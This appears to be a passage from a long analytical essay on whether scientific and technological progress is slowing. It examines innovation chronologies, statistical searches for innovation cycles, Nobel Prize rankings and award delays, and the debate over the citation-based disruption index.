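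In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), the astronomer Gerald Hawkins identified five "mindsteps", or irreversible changes in how people see the world, and fitted an equation to them that predicted the next in 2021 and the two after that in 2045 and 2051. Each predicted gap is a quarter of the one before (24 years, then 6), so all the gaps after 2021 add up to 32 years. The series therefore has to end in 2053, which is a consequence of the equation, much like Huebner's limit.

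Some of the acceleration in long chronologies is surely real, since few historians would say that the tenth century produced as many inventions as the nineteenth. But a list made today exaggerates the contrast by an unknown amount, and the exaggeration is greatest for the recent decades that matter to forecasters.

Splitting also affects Huebner's data. Huebner notes that the chronology includes 37 separate events from space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, about 4% of what his curve gives for those years. He argues that such entries inflate the recent rate, so the true decline must be steeper. That would be right if splitting were the only bias, but recognition lag lowers the recent rate, and nobody can tell from the list alone which effect is larger.

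### Looking for clusters

Economists looking for fifty-year economic waves used much shorter lists of "basic innovations", which were radical enough to create new industries. Mensch used data from a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman to argue that downturns cause these innovations to cluster. As Silverberg recounts, Clark, Freeman and Soete objected that the book's authors had never meant it as a representative sample and had been more concerned with inventions than innovations.

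Later researchers merged several lists and had to decide how to count innovations that appeared in more than one. Alfred Kleinknecht counted an innovation once for every source that included it, as a rough way to give important innovations more weight. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen combined a list by Haustein and Neuwirth with one by van Duijn, and counted each innovation once. When the lists gave different dates for an innovation, they used the earlier one.

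Counting duplicates can create apparent clusters. Suppose innovations arrive at random at a constant rate, and half appear in one source while the other half appear in three. If every appearance counts, the variance of the total is 2.5 times its mean, whereas the two are equal for a Poisson process. A statistical test would then likely detect clustering, even though the innovations arrived independently.

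Kleinknecht supported Mensch's theory, according to de Groot and Franses, while Clark, Freeman and Soete found much weaker clustering, mainly at the start of economic upswings. Freeman and Louçã later described clustering as well established.

One test behind this case, by Kleinknecht and Solomou in 1986, compared the number of innovations in different periods. Such a test can detect a difference between periods fixed in advance. Silverberg objects that Kleinknecht and Solomou based their periods on a dating of the long waves, shifted by a lag, and so may have chosen periods that had unusually many or few innovations by chance. Their statistical tests also assumed a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for counts of zero, one or two innovations a year. The number of innovations also rose over the long run, so later periods would tend to have more innovations even without clusters.

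Silverberg and Verspagen designed the analysis in *Breaking the waves* to avoid these problems. They used Poisson regression, which lets the expected number of innovations change smoothly over time and tests how the actual numbers vary around it. They compared this with a negative binomial model, in which the expected number also varies at random. The negative binomial model fitted better, even when they allowed the Poisson model a more flexible trend, so the data were overdispersed. Silverberg adds that they found no regular spacing between clusters, and no sign that a cluster in one period led to more innovations in the next. They concluded that people who attribute long waves to clusters of basic innovations had claimed more than the evidence supported.

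If compilers know more about some decades than others, that alone could produce overdispersion. The failure to find regular cycles is only moderately strong evidence against them, because the yearly counts are so small that a weak cycle could easily go unnoticed. The merged list has between zero and eight innovations a year, and the trend that de Groot and Franses fitted to it implies about 0.3 a year in 1764 and 2.8 in 1976.

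### Five cycles from the same list

De Groot and Franses searched the same merged list for cycles. They ran 66 regressions, one for each cycle length from 1 to 66 years, and selected the five lengths that fit best compared with their neighbours. They then fitted a single model with all five cycles and an upward trend. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this strong if the cycle did not exist and the rest of the model were correct.

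| Cycle length (years) | p-value | Times the cycle fits into 1764–1976 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0082 | 43 |
| 13 | 0.112 | 16 |
| 24 | 0.0046 | 9 |
| 34 | 0.341 | 6 |
| 61 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |

The 13-year and 34-year cycles are not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the others is weaker than it looks, because the p-values are not adjusted for the search through 66 lengths. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 66, which lowers it to about 0.0008, and only the 61-year cycle is then significant. This correction is too strict because neighbouring lengths give similar results, but the uncorrected p-values are certainly too low.

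The 61-year cycle has other weaknesses. De Groot and Franses assumed that the expected number of innovations grew by a constant percentage each year, but Silverberg and Verspagen found that a more complicated trend fitted better. If the growth rate actually changed over time, the change can show up in the results as a long cycle. Nikolai Kondratiev, an economist who looked for long waves in price and output data in the 1920s, faced a similar criticism. Silverberg explains that an analyst can produce almost any long cycle by choosing a suitable trend to remove. Plain Poisson regression also makes p-values too small when data are overdispersed, and Silverberg and Verspagen had found that this list was.

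De Groot and Franses take some encouragement from the match between their five cycles and cycles that other researchers have found in the economy, but almost any cycle length would match a reported one. Their own survey includes economic and political cycles of 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 17, 20, 23, 32, 40, 50 and 60 years, among others.

The relationship between innovation and the economy also reversed. Between 1750 and 1850, low points in innovation coincided with low points in the economic long wave, but from 1883 to 1970, peaks in innovation coincided with those economic low points. De Groot and Franses say there is too little evidence to tell which pattern will prevail, so even a forecaster who accepted all five cycles would not know whether to expect more innovation or less in the next depression.

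### Dates and the shape of the answer

The choice of date can determine whether innovations look clustered, as Mensch's contrast between inventions and innovations suggested. According to Silverberg, Nakicenovic dated technologies by how fast they spread and found successive waves about 50 years apart in infrastructure such as transport and energy systems. Silverberg and Verspagen did not find this regular pattern in dates of first introduction. Both results could be right, because investment in railways or power grids may come in regular waves even if the underlying inventions do not.

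Each method also limits the results it can produce. Huebner's formula has one main hump, so it could not reveal several cycles. Kurzweil's straight line cannot show a recent slowdown. The regression used by de Groot and Franses describes any departure from its trend as a sum of waves, even if the real cause was one war or one unusually productive decade. A good fit shows that a curve can summarise the data, but other curves may fit equally well and imply very different futures.

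A fairer comparison would fit several models to the same list up to a year such as 1950 and see which best predicted the following decades. Huebner's projections for 2018 and 2038 can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe the economic limit of technology. His curve also predicts how many events should appear in each year after 2003, but testing this would require extending the chronology by the same standards.

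### What a well-made list can establish

Lists are more reliable for comparing places than periods. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract 54,079 technological innovations from English Wikipedia, each dated to the year it first became workable. The data stop at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet fully cover more recent innovations. Over the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than 10% of the world's population accounted for half of its innovations. Comparing countries over the same years largely removes recognition lag, if their innovations gain recognition at similar speeds.

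Buera and colleagues tested whether English Wikipedia favours English-speaking countries by comparing each country's innovations per person with its patent applications per person for 1970–1999. The two measures were strongly related, and English-speaking countries did not have systematically more innovations than expected from their patent applications. But this test compares countries within one recent period, so it would not reveal whether Wikipedia's editors write more about the twentieth century than the eighteenth.

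That gap matters because Buera and colleagues' results over time conflict with Huebner's. They find that innovations per person rose greatly worldwide over the very long run. In the United States they rose steadily for two centuries, including the decades when Huebner's count of patents per person fell by half. In Britain they stagnated after the First Industrial Revolution, and in Germany and France they declined after the Second World War. A forecaster who studied only one country could therefore see either a slowdown or continuous growth, depending on the country. Each country total covers the preceding 50 years, so a change that began in 1980 would show only partly by 1999.

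Large differences between distant periods are more reliable than small differences between neighbouring ones. Silverberg estimated that the arrival rate of basic innovations grew by 0.5% to 1% a year, which would multiply it by 2.7 to 7.3 over two centuries. If the true rate was constant, compilers must have missed 63% to 86% of the basic innovations at the beginning that they would have included at the end. Some historians may find the lower figure believable. By contrast, changing a few dates or the rule about duplicates could reverse a 20% difference between two decades.

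Compilers can make such checks easier by giving separate dates for each entry's invention and first use, and by marking which entries improve on earlier ones. Other researchers can then merge the 37 shuttle events into one, or redate every entry, and see whether the result holds. To measure the effect of hindsight, they could compare chronologies published decades apart. If one from 1900 and one from 2000 both show a surge in the thirty years before publication, the surge probably comes from compilers favoring recent events. If the later list still shows a surge in 1870–1900, the case that it really happened is much stronger, because those years were no longer recent when the list was compiled.

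## Prizes and expert rankings

A count of breakthroughs based on a list depends on what the list's compiler thought worth including. With prizes, experts make that choice, picking a few winners a year under fairly stable rules. In a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen used the Nobel Prizes to examine whether the best discoveries had become more important over time.

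### Ranking discoveries in pairs

Collison and Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. In physics, 93 researchers from leading university departments judged 1,370 pairs, according to the essay's description of its method, as quoted by the blog Nanopolitan. Collison and Nielsen grouped discoveries by the decade in which they were made, not the decade in which they won the prize.

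Clancy's *Science is getting harder* explains how these choices became a score for each decade. The score is the probability that a judge would prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random one from another decade, so an average decade scores about 50%.

Physics scored highest from the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics. It did well again in the 1960s and then declined (UnHerd, 2018). In both chemistry and medicine, by contrast, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century scored higher than those from the first half, and Clancy sees no obvious trend after 1950.

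The physics scores are less precise than one might expect from 1,370 comparisons, because they cover few discoveries. If a decade has ten prize-winning discoveries, replacing one that wins half its comparisons with one that wins 90% raises the decade's score by four percentage points. Surveying more physicists would not remove this sensitivity to individual discoveries.

The score also ignores how much more important one discovery is than another. Suppose one decade produced one discovery worth 100 and nine worth 1, while another produced ten worth 2. The first decade's total is 109 and the second's is 20, but a random discovery from the first would beat one from the second only one time in ten. When impact is heavy-tailed, the decade with the lower score may have contributed far more.

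### From level scores to falling efficiency

Collison and Nielsen compared these scores with the growth in research effort. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *We’re Spending More On Scientific Research*, they concluded that scientists were producing the most important breakthroughs at a near-constant rate despite spending far more time and money. On that view, science has become much less efficient per dollar and per person.

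The survey can't measure the rate of breakthroughs directly, because the Nobel rules limit the number of winners. According to *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), a year's physics prize can honour at most two contributions and three people, and it can't be awarded posthumously. The number of prizes would therefore barely change even if the number of great discoveries tripled.

Clancy's argument for falling efficiency avoids this problem. If the number of candidates grows while the number of prizes stays the same, committees can be more selective, so the winners should be more important on average. Suppose committees always pick the ten best discoveries of a decade, and one decade has twice as many candidates as another. If the candidates in both decades come from the same distribution of importance, a random winner from the larger pool will be more important than a random winner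 from the smaller one about 73% of the time.

The numbers of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, but the scores for chemistry and medicine did not improve to match. If committees pick the best work, this is fairly good evidence that the yield per researcher fell, but it doesn't show why. The easiest discoveries may already have been made, or the additional researchers may have been less likely to make a great discovery than those already working. Highly capable AI systems could make up for a shortage of able researchers, but they could not restore the supply of easy discoveries.

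### What the judges could and could not see

Today's scientists learned about older discoveries from textbooks, which may make those discoveries seem more important. Physicists, for example, spend much of their training on quantum mechanics. But if this bias explained the results, chemists and biologists should also have preferred discoveries from the early twentieth century, and they did not. The bias could still be stronger in physics than in other fields.

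Scientists may also favour work that led to their own research. A biologist who edits genes every day has reason to value the discoveries behind gene editing, whereas a panel in 1950 might have cared more about vitamins. Repeating the survey with the same pairs every twenty years would show how much the rankings depend on when the judges live. According to UnHerd, Collison and Nielsen conceded that it is "surprisingly difficult" to measure scientific progress meaningfully.

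The prizes also cover only part of science. John Ioannidis, Ioana-Alina Cristea and Kevin Boyack matched the science prizes of 1995–2017 to 114 fields. Five fields, including particle physics and cell biology, won more than half of the prizes while publishing 10% of the papers, according to CERN Courier's *Particles mean prizes* (2020). Collison and Nielsen suggested that science may have slowed because it stayed too focused on established fields, and hoped new fields would speed it up again. A survey of Nobel winners could easily miss such a recovery, because discoveries in a new field may not fit any of the prizes.

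Collison and Nielsen's graph stops at the end of the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes their explanation that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize, too few to score the 1990s. Three seems too low for physics. By 2018 the committee had honoured at least five physics results published after 1990: Bose–Einstein condensation in a gas, neutrino oscillations, the accelerating expansion of the universe, graphene and gravitational waves. Collison and Nielsen may have dated some of these to earlier groundwork, but even five is a small sample.

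They thought the shortage of recent winners was suggestive, because committees had passed over the 1990s and 2000s more than any other decades. Some of that shortage must come from the delay between a discovery and its prize. Even the scores for the 1980s were incomplete in 2018, since the 2025 physics and chemistry prizes honoured work from 1984 and 1989.

### How long winners wait

Becattini and colleagues found growing delays in chemistry and medicine as well as in physics. The table compares prizes awarded before 1940 with those awarded after 1985.

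| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | More than 20 years, before 1940 | More than 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

They also fitted an exponential curve to the delays. It grows by 1.2% a year for physics and 0.8% for chemistry and medicine, so the typical delay doubles in about 58 and 87 years respectively. If the trends continued, the average physics or chemistry laureate in 2100 would be older than the projected life expectancy in the United States. Because the prizes aren't awarded posthumously, the trend has to slow down at some point.

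Other measurements show the same trend. Clancy looked at the papers behind the prizes in all three fields. Before the 1970s, about 90% of them were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, but by 2015 the ten-year average was close to 50%. Akst, in *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards*, describes a study in which medicine laureates of 1983–2015 were 7.6 years older on average than those of 1950–1982. Both groups had done their prizewinning research at about the same age, so most of the difference came from a longer wait for the prize.

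Delays still vary widely within a single year. Times Higher Education noted that the 2010 physics prize honoured graphene six years after the key paper, while that year's medicine prize came 32 years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

### Correcting a recent count

An analyst can try to correct a recent count for prizes that have yet to come. Suppose half of all prizeworthy discoveries win within 20 years, and eight discoveries from a period about 20 years ago have won so far. Dividing eight by one half gives an estimated total of 16. Even if the one half is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 10 to 27, because chance affects how many discoveries have won by now.

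A larger problem is that the share of prizeworthy discoveries that win within 20 years, taken here as one half, has to be estimated from older discoveries. If the delay between discovery and prize is growing, this share will be lower for recent discoveries. The table shows how much this matters if an earlier period of the same length produced sixteen prizeworthy discoveries.

| Share that win within 20 years | Estimated total | Change from the earlier period |
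|---|---|---|
| 89% | 9 | Down 44% |
| 50% | 16 | None |
| 40% | 20 | Up 25% |
| 25% | 32 | Up 100% |

The same eight prizes can indicate a collapse or a doubling, depending on what share of prizes is assumed to come within 20 years of the discovery. In physics, that share was 89% before 1940 and 40% after 1985. Nobody can measure the share for recent discoveries until the late prizes have been awarded, and by then the correction is unnecessary.

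Using the most recent delays can hide a real decline in great discoveries. Becattini and colleagues group prizes by award year, so future prizes will not change the delays already recorded. But if great discoveries become rarer, committees have to look further back for winners, and the recorded delays grow. An analyst who mistakes this for slower recognition will scale up the recent count and may cancel out the decline.

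The correction also assumes that every prizeworthy discovery will eventually win. Some discoverers will die before winning, and all sixteen discoveries compete with older work for a limited number of prizes.

Comparing periods after the same amount of time avoids some of these difficulties. For example, the prizes that work from the 1960s had won by 1980 could be compared with those that work from the 2000s had won by 2020. Schwichtenberg does something similar in *Is scientific progress slowing down*, noting that if he had counted prizes in 1980, the most recent years would have looked poor then too. But he calculates that the average delay before a prize rose from 14.25 years before 1990 to 26.04 years afterwards, and argues that if the delay had not changed, work from the 2000s should already have won many prizes. His comparison shows that recent work wins later than it used to, but the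 cause could be either fewer great discoveries or slower recognition.

### Fewer great discoveries or a longer queue

Santo Fortunato, who worked on the delay study with Becattini, took the growing delay as a sign that science was "running out of fundamental discoveries", according to Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, told the magazine that the awards may instead be failing to keep up with a growing number of breakthroughs.

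The queue for a prize could lengthen even if the rate of discovery stayed constant. Suppose a field makes three prizeworthy discoveries every two years, and a committee honours one a year in the order they were made. After 60 years, the field has made 90 discoveries and the committee has awarded 60 prizes. The sixtieth prize goes to a discovery made in year 40, so its discoverer has waited 20 years, and the delay will keep growing by a year every three years.

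Becattini and colleagues reject the queue explanation partly because graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe won prizes quickly. Clancy makes a similar point about the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But a committee with a long queue could move an outstanding discovery to the front, so a few fast prizes are weak evidence against a queue. Becattini and colleagues' other reason is the lack of recent advances on the scale of relativity. This is also weak evidence, because such advances are rare. If one arrives every thirty years on average, there is a 37% chance that a given thirty-year period will have none.

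The best argument from prize delays that discoveries are becoming scarcer rests on a comparison between fields. Longer lives and more scientists should affect every field about equally, so the faster growth of delays in physics needs an explanation specific to physics. Scarcer discoveries would be one, but another is that physicists now have to wait longer for experiments. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, experimenters found it in 2012, and the prize came a year later, so almost all of the delay was the time it took to confirm the idea.

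The 2026 physics prize is similar. *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026) reports that in 1988 Halzen sketched a way to detect neutrinos using Antarctic ice. The resulting observatory, IceCube, made the first detections of high-energy neutrinos 25 years later, in 2013, and the prize took another 13 years. Slow confirmation could reflect the growing difficulty of physics, but it can happen without a shortage of ideas or a backlog of finished work.

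Citations could help separate these explanations. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) ranks scientists by how often others cited them. Laureates from 1901 to 1945 reached their highest rank, on average, in the year they won the prize. If recent laureates peaked long before they won, other scientists had already recognised their work and the prize came late, as one would expect with a queue. If they still peak around the year of the prize, most of the delay comes before other scientists accept the work.

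A more direct test would extend Collison and Nielsen's survey to discoveries that have not won a Nobel Prize. If there is a long queue of discoveries that deserve one, judges should prefer many recent discoveries without a prize to older ones with a prize. If great discoveries have become rare, few recent ones should compare well. Judges could undervalue work whose importance is not yet clear, so the test would be more convincing for discoveries at least twenty years old. The Nobel archives could also show whether more people now receive repeated nominations without winning, but nominations stay secret for 50 years.

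### The prizes of 2024 to 2026

The nine science prizes since 2024 fit the pattern of long delays. The table dates each one by the earliest main result or proposal it honours.

| Prize | Work | Earliest date | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2024 | Artificial neural networks | 1982 | 42 |
| Chemistry 2024 | Protein design and structure prediction | 2003 | 21 |
| Medicine 2024 | MicroRNA | 1993 | 31 |
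| Physics 2025 | Quantum effects in electric circuits | 1984 | 41 |
| Chemistry 2025 | Metal–organic frameworks | 1989 | 36 |
| Medicine 2025 | Regulatory T cells | 1995 | 30 |
| Physics 2026 | High-energy cosmic neutrinos | 1988 | 38 |
| Chemistry 2026 | Non-linear effects and autocatalysis in making mirror-image molecules | 1986 | 40 |
| Medicine 2026 | Control of cells with light | 2002 | 24 |

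The average for the nine prizes is about 34 years. Scientific American puts the average gap between the earliest honoured work and the prize at 20 years. The sample is small, and some of the dates are debatable. Dating IceCube from its 2013 detection and the 2024 chemistry prize from the AI system AlphaFold2 would lower the average to 29 years.

The Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry that recognized AI are evidence about different periods. Philip Ball notes in The New World that this recognition might make AI seem an obvious answer to claims that science has become less disruptive. However, the physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks from the 1980s, so it belongs to that decade in a count by date of discovery. It could have raised the 1980s score in Collison and Nielsen's survey, but it was awarded six years after the survey.

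Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It had shown its accuracy only four years earlier in a contest that compares predictions with structures that researchers have determined but not yet published, so other scientists could see almost at once how well it worked. Correcting for a typical delay of 20 or 30 years between discovery and prize would overestimate how many discoveries like this one are still awaiting recognition.

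## Citations and patent texts

Nobel committees honour only a few discoveries a year, but researchers can use citations to score tens of millions of papers and patents by the same rule. The best-known result from these scores is that science and technology have become much less disruptive since the Second World War. Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline is real.

### How the disruption index works

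The disruption index, also called the CD index, is a score from −1 to 1 for whether later work cites a paper or patent without citing the sources it built on. The formula is

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) defines Ni as the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. Nj is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and Nk is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

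Suppose six later papers cite the new paper but not its sources, three cite both, and one cites only the sources. The score is (6 − 3)/(6 + 3 + 1), or 0.3. The idea is that later authors don't need to cite a paper's sources if the paper makes them obsolete, but will usually cite them if it extends them. Researchers call work that extends its sources consolidating.

| Situation | Ni | Nj | Nk | D |
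|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Most citing papers also cite the sources | 3 | 6 | 1 | −0.30 |
| The sources remain very popular | 6 | 3 | 91 | 0.03 |
| Hardly anyone cites the paper | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The database lists no references for the paper | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Mutual citation can sharply lower a paper's disruption score. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle in the same issue of a physics journal, and each cited the other. Every later paper that cited both teams therefore added to Nj for each of them. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that this moved the two papers from the top 4% of scores to the bottom 1%, although the discovery set off what physicists call the November Revolution.

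### What a citation window leaves out

To reduce right-censoring, most studies use a version of the index, written CD5, that counts only later papers published within five years of the original.

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published a paper on quantum mechanics that later became central to the study of entanglement. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* dates the take-off in the 1935 paper's citations to 1994, more than half a century after a five-year window would have closed. Patents collect citations much more slowly than papers, so many five-year patent scores must depend on only one or two citations.

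As with the delay before a Nobel Prize, late recognition distorts a comparison between periods only if it has become more or less common, and nobody can check this yet for recent decades. Counting citations for thirty years after publication would identify more of the papers that were recognized late, but in 2026 those counts are complete only for work published by 1996.

The index also doesn't measure whether a disruptive paper stays influential. *Senior scientists' disruptive results are "longer-lasting"* (Wang, 2026) describes a measure of persistent disruption that first selects papers with high disruption scores and then checks how far later work displaces them. Deng and colleagues earlier used this approach and found that the share of persistently disruptive papers is rising, even though papers displace their predecessors less than they used to, because their successors also displace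 them less. A forecaster could therefore conclude from the same citations that disruption is rising or falling, depending on whether it has to last.

### A fall of around 90%

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* in *Nature*. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, according to the University of Minnesota's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*. Their main trends cover 1945 to 2010 for papers and 1980 to 2010 for patents.

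*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) summarises the result as a drop of around 90% in the average disruption score, to values close to zero. For papers, the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. For patents, it fell from 0.30 to 0.06 in computers and communications and from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine.

Disruptive work declined as a proportion of the total but stayed constant in absolute terms, as Science Media Centre Spain (2023) noted when the paper came out. Many news reports nevertheless took the decline to mean that breakthroughs were disappearing. In a later study of 41 million papers, Li and colleagues also found that the share of papers with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers remained stable.

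Suppose a field published 10,000 papers in one decade and 40,000 in a later one, with 200 highly disruptive papers in each. The share fell from 2% to 0.5%, but the steady count suggests about 200 for the next decade. The forecast is less clear if AI helps scientists write four times as many papers. Applying the latest share to 160,000 papers gives 800 highly disruptive ones, while extending the historical pattern, in which the extra papers added no highly disruptive ones, still gives 200.

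The historical pattern is a better guide than assuming a constant share, which the record contradicts. Additional research may still be useful. Scientists may have split their results into more papers, in which case the number of papers grew faster than the amount of research.

*Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) attributes the reported decline largely to the exponential growth of papers, patents and citations, which dilutes the average. This is a good reply to the claim that fewer breakthroughs now occur each year, but a weaker one to Park, Leahey and Funk, whose claim concerns the average paper.

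### Papers with no recorded references

A more serious objection is that some papers' references are missing from the database. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that a fault in plotting software dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents from two of the 2023 graphs. All of them had a score of exactly 1, and the averages still included them.

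If a database lists no references for a paper, Nj and Nk are both zero, and one citation is enough for a perfect score. In SciSciNet, the open database that Holst and colleagues used for papers, 97% of the papers with perfect scores had no recorded references. The critics examined a random sample of the original documents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

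Records without references become less common over time, and this alone can make the average score fall steeply. Suppose 30 of 100 early papers lack recorded references and score 1, while the other 70 average 0.02. The overall average is 0.31. If only 2 of 100 later papers lack references and the other 98 still average 0.02, the overall average is 0.04, a fall of 87% without any change in how people cite properly recorded papers.

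When Holst and colleagues removed the perfect scores, the decline nearly disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also added a yes-or-no variable to the 2023 statistical model to mark missing references. The model then explained 95% of the variation in paper scores, up from 15%, so in their data the index mostly reflected whether a database had listed a paper's references.

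In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' data were at fault. About 20% of the SciSciNet papers they could match to another database were not research, and the sample contained millions of editorials and book reviews, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 also appeared in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the main 2023 result, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. They added that some great papers do cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen.

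This reply greatly weakens the hand check, but Holst and colleagues had also removed the perfect scores from the Web of Science data, and the decline in papers almost vanished there as well. Removing every perfect score is a crude test because it discards the most disruptive papers along with the errors. Including a variable for missing references is a better test, and both sides have done so.

With that variable included, Park and colleagues still find declines of 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents, both very unlikely to be due to chance. The decline for papers is only about a fifth of the original falls in the social and physical sciences, while the decline for patents is between 44% and 65% of the falls in the two categories above. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other things, such as the number of references in each paper.

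The two sides describe similar results so differently because they compare the remaining decline with different baselines. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, announced that almost the entire decline disappears once the errors are corrected. INSEAD, Park's business school, stressed how big the remaining decline still is by comparing it with the difference in score between Nobel laureates' papers and ordinary ones. At 0.082, the decline is close to that difference of about 0.09 but small beside the original decline of 0.36 or more.

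Nature published the critique and a reply in August 2026. By then, Holst and colleagues had changed their title to the milder claim that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Curry and Waltman, who take no side, point out that Park and colleagues were not allowed to share the Web of Science records, so outsiders could not easily check either case. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved, but that there were signs of a possible compromise.

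### Longer reference lists

Correctly recorded references can also distort the disruption index. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) argues that the index falls as papers cite more sources. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which raises both Nj and Nk.

Suppose each paper that cites a new paper has a 2% chance of also citing any particular source in the new paper's reference list. If the list has 10 sources, 18% of the citing papers will cite at least one of them, and this rises to 55% if the list has 40. If Nk is zero, the expected score drops from 0.63 to −0.11, even though the new paper displaces each of its sources just as much in both cases.

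After adjusting for such changes in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen and colleagues found trends no larger than noise. Park, Leahey and Funk object that the steepest decline happened between 1945 and 1990, before this sample begins. They also point out that the sample excludes papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may remove disruptive work. Both objections are fair, but a stable index after 1995 would still matter to forecasters, because the recent trend is more useful to them than the postwar one.

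One possible remedy is to drop Nk from the formula. Park and colleagues did this and still found a decline, but they found a flat trend in citation networks they had randomly rearranged. The flat trend is weak evidence, because almost no later paper in a random network cites both a paper and one of its sources. Nj, the number of papers that do, therefore stays close to zero however long the reference lists become, so the random network cannot show how longer lists affect real scores.

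*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reaches a different result when it leaves the term Nk out of the index. Two simplified versions of the index then follow a path similar to the paper's measure of work that connects distant fields, which has risen. So the direction of the trend may depend on the data and on whether the index includes Nk.

The 2023 patent data also lacked many citations near the beginning and end, according to work by Macher and colleagues described in the 2024 preprint of *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. When they added the missing citations, disruption increased in several areas of technology linked to computing.

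If longer reference lists push scores towards zero, a paper in 2010 would have had to displace its sources more thoroughly than one in 1960 to score as highly disruptive. So although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable, the number that met the 1960 standard could have risen.

### An inventory of 105 studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend in disruption and says that the large majority report a decline, as Park and colleagues did. Three of its five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk, so the review is not independent of their earlier work. The team collected 1,587 works that cite any of four articles on the index, and kept those that measured disruption over time. Some of these studies reported the trend only as a side result, which makes it less likely that researchers published only striking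 declines.

The studies are not fully independent, because at least 36 used Microsoft Academic Graph or one of two databases derived from it, SciSciNet and OpenAlex. If references are missing from the original records, all 36 could be affected. The inventory also counts *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* as evidence of decline because it found less foundational work within fields, although the paper emphasises the growth of work that connects fields.

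Studies that don't rely on citations are more useful as a check. Bowen and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, analyzed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Missing references could not have caused that decline. Other studies in the inventory cover 4,114 car models, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, but have little bearing on how fast science advances. Some may also have a problem similar to missing references, because the first products in a collection have no recorded predecessors to resemble and so tend to look original.

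### Whether the index measures innovation

Even a perfectly measured decline would matter only if citation patterns reveal something about ideas. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue that they do not in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Researchers cite for many reasons, including persuasion, and a paper that no one would call a breakthrough can score 0.33 on the index with only three later papers involved.

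Larrègue and Gingras then compare countries, using data from a 2026 paper in Science by Cui and colleagues. Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded systems may have different citing habits or replace international references with local ones.

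Their case is strong against ranking countries by this index and against treating a positive score as a sign of a scientific revolution. It is weaker against averages within one field, where citing habits are more alike. Park and colleagues report that Nobel-winning papers have an average CD5 of 0.131, compared with 0.040 for all papers, and that 37 landmark patents average 0.270, compared with 0.123 for all patents, so the index carries some information about importance. But citing habits also change over time, so a change in the index between 1950 and 2000 could mislead in the same way as a difference between Nigeria and China.

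The average paper probably displaces its sources less than a paper did in 1945, but the decline is much smaller than the 90% reported in 2023, and it may have stopped in the mid-1990s. The evidence for patents is mixed. The adjusted decline from 1980 to 2010 is larger, but the data are missing citations, and Macher and colleagues found a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008. None of the evidence shows that the number of breakthroughs per year has fallen, so the 2023 paper does not justify cutting their expected arrival rate by 90%.

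### Breakthroughs in the words of patents

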